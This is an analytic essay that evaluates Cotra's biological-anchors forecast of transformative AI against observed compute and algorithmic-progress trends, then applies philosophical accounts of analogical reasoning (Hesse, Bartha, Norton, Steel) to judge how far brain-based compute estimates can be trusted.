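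Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude, from the 10^23 FLOP that trained GPT-3 to a requirement of about 10^35. Closing that gap from 2020 takes 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold, which gives 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later, at 2050, because she didn't expect the early pace to last. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached her cap of 1% of GDP. Combined with her other rates, this slows growth after 2025 to about 2.4-fold a year, so the gap closes around 2050.

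The observed rate can't last indefinitely either. Crox thought physical compute could keep growing at the same pace only until about 2030, after which a leading company would need data centres costing close to a trillion dollars.

Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters over such a distance. To allow a check of this, the dates in the table count from GPT-3 in 2020 and assume each growth rate stays constant, which makes the later dates too early.

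| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the rate Cotra expected, 18 years separate the short-horizon anchor from the evolution anchor, so the choice of anchor mattered a good deal. At the observed rate, the ten orders of magnitude between them take less than ten years to cover. Alexander's claim therefore holds at the observed rate, but this also means that the dates people now find plausible are little evidence of which anchor is correct. Of the five anchors, only the lifetime anchor gives a date that has already passed.

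### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and he takes this as a sign that the method was sound. But Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. Correcting only the growth rates (12-fold growth against 2.5-fold, in his comparison) moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. When he also lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, the model gave late 2028. The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios he then worked out by hand, which range from 2026 to 2035.

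Crox based his new requirement on the AI models of late 2024 rather than on a brain. He guessed that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their training at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP. He then extrapolated using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes another six orders of magnitude. That estimate still relies a little on biology, because Davidson based it partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size. But Crox's result depends mostly on the 2.5%, which he admits is hard to ground in evidence. Because the 2030 date depends on replacing the brain anchor, it can't be evidence for that anchor.

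Even an unaltered model could give the right date because its errors cancel out. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted around the year 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Like Moravec, they left out training compute, but if AGI arrives by 2030, their dates will look better than Cotra's. Leaving out training compute makes a forecast too early, while underestimating how much companies will spend makes it too late.

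The past six years have tested forecasts of the supply of compute, but nobody has observed how much compute transformative AI requires. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy is growing nowhere near that fast. Slow adoption could delay that growth for a while even if such software existed, but there is no agreement that any existing model qualifies.

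Whether progress counts as more supply or a lower requirement is also partly a bookkeeping choice. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson notes that better software can count either as reducing the compute AGI requires or as increasing effective compute. Alexander counts it as supply, so he can say that Cotra misestimated one growth rate. If it is counted as a lower requirement instead, her largest error was about how fast the requirement falls as researchers learn more, which is the relationship Yudkowsky said nobody knew. I think this supports Yudkowsky more than the retrospective suggests.

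Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting a switch to methods that use computation differently, since Alexander sees no such switch so far. The nearest thing is test-time compute, introduced around 2024, which lets a model work for longer before it answers. It sped up progress on long tasks, and Cotra's training totals don't include it, but Alexander thinks it was too small to explain her error. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a more general argument, that AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better in the meantime.

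### How fast methods improve

The threefold yearly gain that Alexander uses is very uncertain. A 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI collects the main estimates for language models. Ho and colleagues produced some of them in 2024 and 2025, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker produced another in 2025. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

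| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative method | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI essay, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others 95%. All of the central estimates are far above Cotra's 30%.

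One way to get such a figure is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute each later model needed to reach it. With few models to compare, the estimates can be far off. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the compute to train. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 240-million-fold gain in a year. MIRI's data give gains of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the trends.

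The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues did this, assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption is false and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

MIRI's estimate is also for catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. Cotra needed to know how quickly the compute needed for a new ability falls before any model has it. These rates can differ a lot. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger language model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This method doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the larger model in the first place.

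Effective compute has a further problem, which is that the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the scale of training. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The researchers ran nothing larger than 10^18 FLOP, so the last figure is a very speculative extrapolation, but the growing advantage in the measured range is harder to dismiss.

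Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical case in which a new algorithm improves compute efficiency by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. If real algorithms behave like this, no single factor converts compute used with today's methods into 2020 FLOP. Cotra stated her requirement in 2020 FLOP, at a scale about twelve orders of magnitude beyond anything developers had run with 2020 methods. Probably no one can say how far along that scale a modern model is.

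This would be a problem even after transformative AI arrived. Suppose it arrives in 2032. If methods had improved twofold a year since 2020, they would have added 3.6 orders of magnitude to effective compute, and if they had improved fiftyfold a year, they would have added 20. A forecaster who couldn't narrow that range would know the arrival date and the physical compute, but not whether the requirement in 2020 FLOP had been anywhere near 10^35.

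### Existing models against the anchors

Physical compute is easier to compare with biology. GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 20 times the lifetime figure before Cotra's adjustments. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Published estimates for Grok 4 are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published estimates for that year's leading closed models.

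To compare Grok 4 with Cotra's anchors, we have to convert its compute into 2020 FLOP by accounting for five years of algorithmic progress. The result depends almost entirely on the rate of progress we assume.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Anchors whose median it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 2 × 10^27 | None |
| 3-fold | 10^29 | Lifetime |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10^31 | Lifetime, short horizon |
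| 50-fold | 2 × 10^35 | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

Grok 4 is not transformative. If the algorithmic gain was threefold, that fact counts against the lower part of the lifetime anchor's distribution, to which Cotra gave little weight. If it was tenfold, it also counts against the lower half of the short-horizon anchor. If it was fiftyfold, her central estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI would already look too low. So if algorithmic progress was fast enough, the evidence that Cotra underestimated it is also evidence that she underestimated the compute requirement. These two errors would shift her forecast in opposite directions.

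None of this is a clean test, because Cotra's neural-network anchors describe a model with about as many parameters as a brain has synapses, and nobody has trained one. Alexander confuses METR's time horizons with Cotra's horizon length when he rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that AI models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours.

Today's models are impressive but still fall short of an ordinary employee in some settings. In February 2026, Alexander judged that they could do tasks that take a person hours, close to a full day. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* describes tests of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. According to the report, "None met our employee standard", though these two models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.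 One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but they are closer to what Cotra meant by transformative than exam-question benchmarks are.

Llama 3.1 had already shown that the transfer gap from a lifetime was more than 1.6 orders of magnitude with the methods of 2024. Grok 4 raises that lower bound to 2.7 with the methods of 2025, though it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.7 given Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute. The bound also applies only to the methods developers chose, so it doesn't rule out much better results from the same compute. GPT-5's performance with a fifth of Grok 4's compute suggests there was room for improvement.

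### Cotra's revisions and the dispute of 2025

Cotra moved her median to 2040 before most of this evidence existed, and the Epoch AI essay puts her latest estimate "probably somewhere in the 2030s". She said the 2022 revision came largely from thinking and talking with people, and less from events in the world. She also revised several parts of the model, not just algorithmic progress. This complicates Alexander's account, in which one bad parameter spoiled a good forecast. Even in 2020, other reasonable choices would have given an earlier date.

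Kokotajlo found this when he changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. In the LessWrong thread of December 2025, Yudkowsky asked why people didn't just admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could yield 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

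Yudkowsky's main charge in that thread was that Open Philanthropy had based its grants and public message on a median of 30 years or more and low estimates of the risk of catastrophe. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had held real power there before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. One reply was that many staff did expect AI sooner, and that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk than he described. Someone who had worked on Davidson's model added that its basic argument was in place by December 2021. These recollections from people close to the foundation don't show how any particular grant was decided, but they make it harder to treat Cotra's median as the foundation's settled view.

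*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's forecasts with those from a 2022 tournament of 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Estimates for the largest runs around 2025 are in the hundreds of millions, so her forecast was too high by a factor of two or three, and spending had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2030.

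A commenter also pointed to Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI and that getting from ChatGPT to AGI would take surprisingly long. Yudkowsky answered that "You can do better by saying 'I don't know'" than by saying a lot of wrong things.

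That criticism is fair for Cotra's date, but not for her forecast of spending. Her view on spending was definite, most forecasters disagreed with it, and she turned out much closer to the truth. But she based that forecast on reasoning about companies and budgets, so its success doesn't support the biological analogy.

### Where forecasts stand now

According to Alexander, people who still forecast dates beyond the 2040s mostly expect the present approach to fail. Those who expect AI early can point to the continued growth in spending. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the compute used to serve customers, so they don't measure spending on training runs alone.

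The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He argues that recent gains have relied on letting models compute for longer, which gets expensive quickly, and on training that works only where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks tend to cover those areas, so they may make progress look broader than it is.

If Ord is right, the biological estimates will matter more again. At 10.7-fold annual growth, an error of three orders of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by about three years. If physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving threefold a year, the same error would move it by more than six years.

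## What a sound forecast by analogy requires

If growth in compute slows and the biological estimates matter more again, forecasters will need to know how far to trust them. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem for analogies in physics, medicine and archaeology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable rule for separating good analogies from bad ones, or even a plausible candidate. But philosophers have learned a good deal about why particular analogies fail, and much of it applies to AI forecasts.

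Some similarities weaken an argument by analogy and some differences strengthen it, so the simplest approach, counting similarities and subtracting differences, doesn't work. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is freezing, which makes it more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. Yet ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, since cold makes life harder. The evolution anchor also relies on a difference. Engineers have foresight and natural selection does not, which is the main reason to treat evolution's computation as an upper bound.

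### Similarities between domains and causes within them

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) explained why counting similarities fails. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are the similarities and differences between the source and the target, from vertical relations, which hold within each of them and are usually causal. In the argument that Mars may support life because Earth does, the Sun lighting both planets is a horizontal relation, and the effect of sunlight on living things is a vertical one.

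Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, quotes Hesse on whether we could infer that there are people on the Moon because there are people on Earth. Hesse answers that the argument is weak or invalid if the Moon differs from Earth in ways that tend to prevent people from living there. The Moon's lack of air therefore counts heavily against the argument, and its colour is irrelevant.

Most of the differences Yudkowsky lists between brains and computers are horizontal. Neurons are slower and noisier than chips, and brains evolved, whereas people design computers. On Hesse's account, each difference matters only if it changes how much computation an ability requires. An objector has to explain what that change is, and a forecaster has to explain why computation and ability are connected.

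The connection between compute and ability is loose in brains, the source of the analogy. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's, although nearly all the extra ones are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. The connection is much tighter among neural networks, where researchers have measured how performance improves with compute. This reverses the usual analogy, in which people use a well-understood source to learn about the target. Cotra takes one number from the brain, but she bases nearly all her assumptions about how compute produces ability on machines.

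Hesse set three requirements for a good analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, the relations among properties within each must be causal, and no essential property of the source may turn out to be missing from the target. The third requirement explains why physicists had to give up treating heat as a fluid. The comparison had helped them describe how heat spreads, but heat is not conserved as a fluid is.

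According to the encyclopedia, all three requirements are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the attraction, but his inference was good. The encyclopedia also notes that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, an estimate of the computation needed to produce a brain depends heavily on how brains evolved, while Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to run a model of a brain hardly does.

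### What an advocate owes a critic

Paul Bartha used this point in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), where he starts from the vertical relation. He first requires a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature to be inferred. He also requires that no critical difference prevent the same connection from holding in the target.

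Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so we might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess the guess, we check whether any step in the proof for rectangles relies on something missing in three dimensions. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, describes this assessment as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite, moderately sceptical critic.

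An advocate can defend Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate quite well in such a conversation. They can say that a brain's abilities come from signals passing between neurons, so a model that reproduces the important effects of those signals should have the same abilities. The critic can then ask about particular steps, such as whether a neuron's chemistry matters, and experiments can help answer those questions.

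The lifetime anchor does worse because a new network lacks the learning method that evolution gave people, which is a critical difference. Cotra tries to correct for this with a thousandfold adjustment, but Bartha's requirements don't help determine whether a thousand is the right number.

*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticizes Bartha's criteria for depending on ambiguous words such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical". Forecasters can make "critical" more precise, because they are inferring a number. A difference is critical to an upper bound if it could raise the computation needed above that bound. The greater precision of chips is not critical to an upper bound, because it can only reduce the computation needed. It is a problem for a central estimate, though, if nobody knows how large the reduction is.

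Even an analogy that meets both of Bartha's requirements supports only a modest conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between calling a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate and giving it a probability, and Bartha defends analogies only for the first purpose. A median date is a claim about probability, so it needs further support.

An old disagreement about life on other planets resembles the one between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued from the similarities between Earth and the other planets that it was "not unreasonable" to think they were inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Karnofsky likewise defends a weak conclusion, while Yudkowsky, like Mill, stresses how much we don't know.

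### The fact behind an analogy

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the search for general criteria for good analogies is hopeless. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each one depends on a particular fact about both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. To find out how good the analogy is, we have to investigate that fact.

Galileo, for instance, saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon that grew and joined the advancing edge of sunlight. He concluded that they were mountain peaks and calculated that the highest rose about four miles. His inference relied on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way on the Moon and on Earth. Once he accepted this, it didn't matter how else the Moon resembled Earth.

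Norton's most useful example for forecasters is the Reynolds analogy, because it transfers a quantity. When hot gas flows through a pipe, it loses momentum through friction and loses heat to the walls. Friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard, so engineers infer one from the other with the equation

St = f / 8

where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. On a log scale, the gap between the two is a constant −0.9 orders of magnitude. Engineers know where the equation works because they have tested it. It is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth, layered flow.

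A biological forecaster also wants to infer a quantity that is hard to measure from one that is easier to measure. The corresponding fact would be that the computation a brain needs for a task differs by a known factor from the computation a machine needs for the same task. Nobody has established this for general intelligence or worked out the conditions under which it would hold. By Norton's standard, the brain anchor rests on a conjecture, and the way to improve it is to compare brains and machines on more tasks.

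A forecaster could ask for something stronger, which philosophers call a determination rule. For example, if a used car's value depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, two cars that match on all six are worth the same. Yudkowsky's function relating the state of knowledge to the computing power required would be part of such a rule for AI, but he says we know almost nothing about it. Medical researchers, however, test drugs on animals without a determination rule, partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted.

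### The extrapolator's circle

Animal tests raise a problem that Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers study rats because they can't experiment freely on people. To know whether a result in rats applies to people, they need to know whether rats and people are alike in the relevant ways. But if they already knew enough about people to establish that, they wouldn't need to study rats.

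One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows. A forecaster makes the same mistake by setting the transfer gap at zero because nobody has shown otherwise.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare people with the animal only at the steps where an important difference is likely, so they don't need to know the whole process in people. If differences at several early steps would all show up at a later one, they can check just the later step.

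His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on crops. They cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, and researchers couldn't ethically give them to people to see which animal was the better guide. So they compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of processing was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. The poison also attached to DNA in rat liver cells, and it caused the same kind of mutation in rats as in human cells grown in a laboratory. Rats were therefore the better model for people.

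Human cells also showed more of this DNA damage than rat cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in people. Trott cautions that the different conditions might explain this result, since the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

AI forecasters can use a partial version of this solution by comparing brains and networks on tasks that both perform. An important difference in architecture or learning should change the computation needed for a given level of performance. The model of the fly's visual system and the BabyLM competition are comparisons of roughly this kind. A more systematic test would measure the gap in computation between brains and networks for the same behaviours in insects, then in mice, to find out whether it changes with brain size.

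Even a good series of such tests would require a large extrapolation to humans, because a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the gap grew by half an order of magnitude with each tenfold increase in neurons, it would be 1.5 orders of magnitude larger for humans than for mice.

The analogy between brains and AI faces two further obstacles. A network may perform a task by steps that have no counterpart in a brain, whereas rats and people inherited the same basic liver chemistry from a common ancestor. Researchers could test human cells, but nobody can test part of a transformative AI before someone builds one. Existing models are the nearest substitute, but they are useful only if the eventual system resembles them.

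As existing models become more capable, they become a better substitute and make the analogy easier to check, but forecasters also have less need of biology. This is the extrapolator's circle again. Crox, for example, replaced the brain anchor with an estimate based on the models of late 2024.

### The six cases compared

The table applies these standards to the six cases. General intelligence is physically possible whatever the verdicts, because brains exist.

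| Case | Use made of biology | Relation assumed in both domains | Known differences and their direction | Available tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's running compute | Amount that is probably enough | Reproducing the important signals reproduces the abilities | Neglected detail raises the requirement; better algorithms lower it | Models of neurons and small circuits | Stands as a soft bound; fails as a date for AI |
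| Cotra's neural-network anchors | Central estimate | Similar computation gives similar ability after enough training | Less efficient learning raises it; new methods lower it | Larger training runs; measurements of data needs | Weakened |
| Evolution anchor | Upper bound | A search as large as evolution's would find intelligence again | Direct selection lowers it; simulated environments and past luck raise it | Convergent evolution; timing of evolutionary steps | Weakened, but more likely to hold than not |
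| 20-watt comparison | Date, offered as an absurd parallel | Available power limits ability | Chips use more energy per operation, by a shrinking factor | Same computation on more efficient chips | Fails |
| Machines and organs | Central estimate of the gap | Engineers trail nature by a similar factor in every field | Vary in direction: kidneys beat machines, solar panels beat leaves | More cases, and the same cases at earlier dates | Fails as a constant; weak evidence about the spread |
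| 2020 forecast by 2026 | Central date | None tested; the data concern growth in compute | Methods improved faster than expected, which brings the date forward | Six years of trends | Growth forecast failed; analogy still untested |

The verdicts depend on both the biological figure and how the forecaster uses it. Evolution's computation is a reasonable candidate for an upper bound, but it would be nearly useless as a central estimate, because nobody knows how much computation selecting directly for intelligence would save.

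### What a forecaster should state

Each failure in the table points to something the forecaster left out or got wrong. A forecast should first state exactly which biological quantity corresponds to which engineering quantity. Moravec matched the brain's rate of computation to a computer's, but he also needed the total computation for training. The forecast should also name the ability in question and the year whose methods the figure assumes.

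The forecaster should also explain why the quantity should transfer. George Cayley could do this for flight because he understood why an aircraft needs a high ratio of power to weight. Christiano had no such explanation when he made his comparisons, so he had no principled way to decide whether to keep the solar panel comparison.

Next, the forecast should give the spread of the gap separately from the uncertainty about the biological figure. Suppose the brain's running compute has a spread of one order of magnitude and the gap a spread of 1.6, as in the organ comparisons. If the errors are independent, the combined spread is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's formula this becomes 3.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, which moves the date by about six years in either direction at 3.6-fold annual growth. Uncertainty about horizon length would widen this range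 further.

A forecaster should then test the method on past technology, with the rule fixed in advance. The rule might be that an invention arrives within 20 years of engineers matching nature on some chosen variable. Suppose an advocate thinks this rule works nine times in ten, and a sceptic thinks it works half the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the advocate is right by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If powered flight is a success and fusion a failure, the two cases multiply the odds by 0.36, which favours the sceptic. Five successes in a row would multiply the odds by about 19, but only if the cases weren't chosen for their results.

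Finally, the forecaster should say what evidence would show that there is no link between the biological quantity and the requirement. One example would be a finding that, across many shared tasks, the computation a brain uses is unrelated to the computation a machine needs.

A change in methods could also break a relation that a forecast relies on. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Poor villagers earned more at first. But two crops required a quick harvest, so landowners began renting machines and hired fewer workers. The project had changed how the village's economy worked. Similarly, developers with far more compute may adopt methods for which today's measured relation between compute and ability no longer holds. A forecaster who relies on that relation should say which changes would make them abandon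 it.

### Whether the standards ask too much

One could object that these standards would rule out every forecast of a new technology, because nobody can measure the gap for a machine that doesn't exist. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, Easwaran notes that people typically use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

Bartha objects to Norton's view on similar grounds. Early in an inquiry, researchers often hope to discover the fact of analogy, so they can't be expected to establish it first. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared the light from hydrogen, which has only certain frequencies, with the sound of a tuning fork. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, but the comparison led them to look for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The approach eventually failed, but it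 was reasonable to try.

This is a good defence of studying biological anchors, but it supports only the conclusion that an idea is worth testing, as the physicists concluded. It doesn't justify a median date. The lifetime anchor has been useful as a testable idea because it set a compute threshold that developers have since exceeded without producing transformative AI.

The standards don't exclude every forecast. Cayley's argument about engines would have met most of them almost a century before the Wright brothers flew. A forecaster who can't meet them can still report a wide range, and others can then give the anchor a small weight instead of none.

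How much evidence is enough also depends on how the forecast will be used. Trott suspects that many extrapolations in biology and social science are premature, but says that whether the error is acceptable depends on its harms and benefits. A regulator might reasonably restrict a chemical on evidence from rats alone, because waiting for cancers to appear in people could be much worse than an unnecessary restriction.

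The objection is strongest against the test on past technology. Few inventions had both a natural counterpart and a variable that someone chose in advance, so a forecaster may find only a handful of fair cases. Even a good rule could then look bad by chance, since a rule that works nine times in ten has about a 41% chance of failing at least once in five cases.
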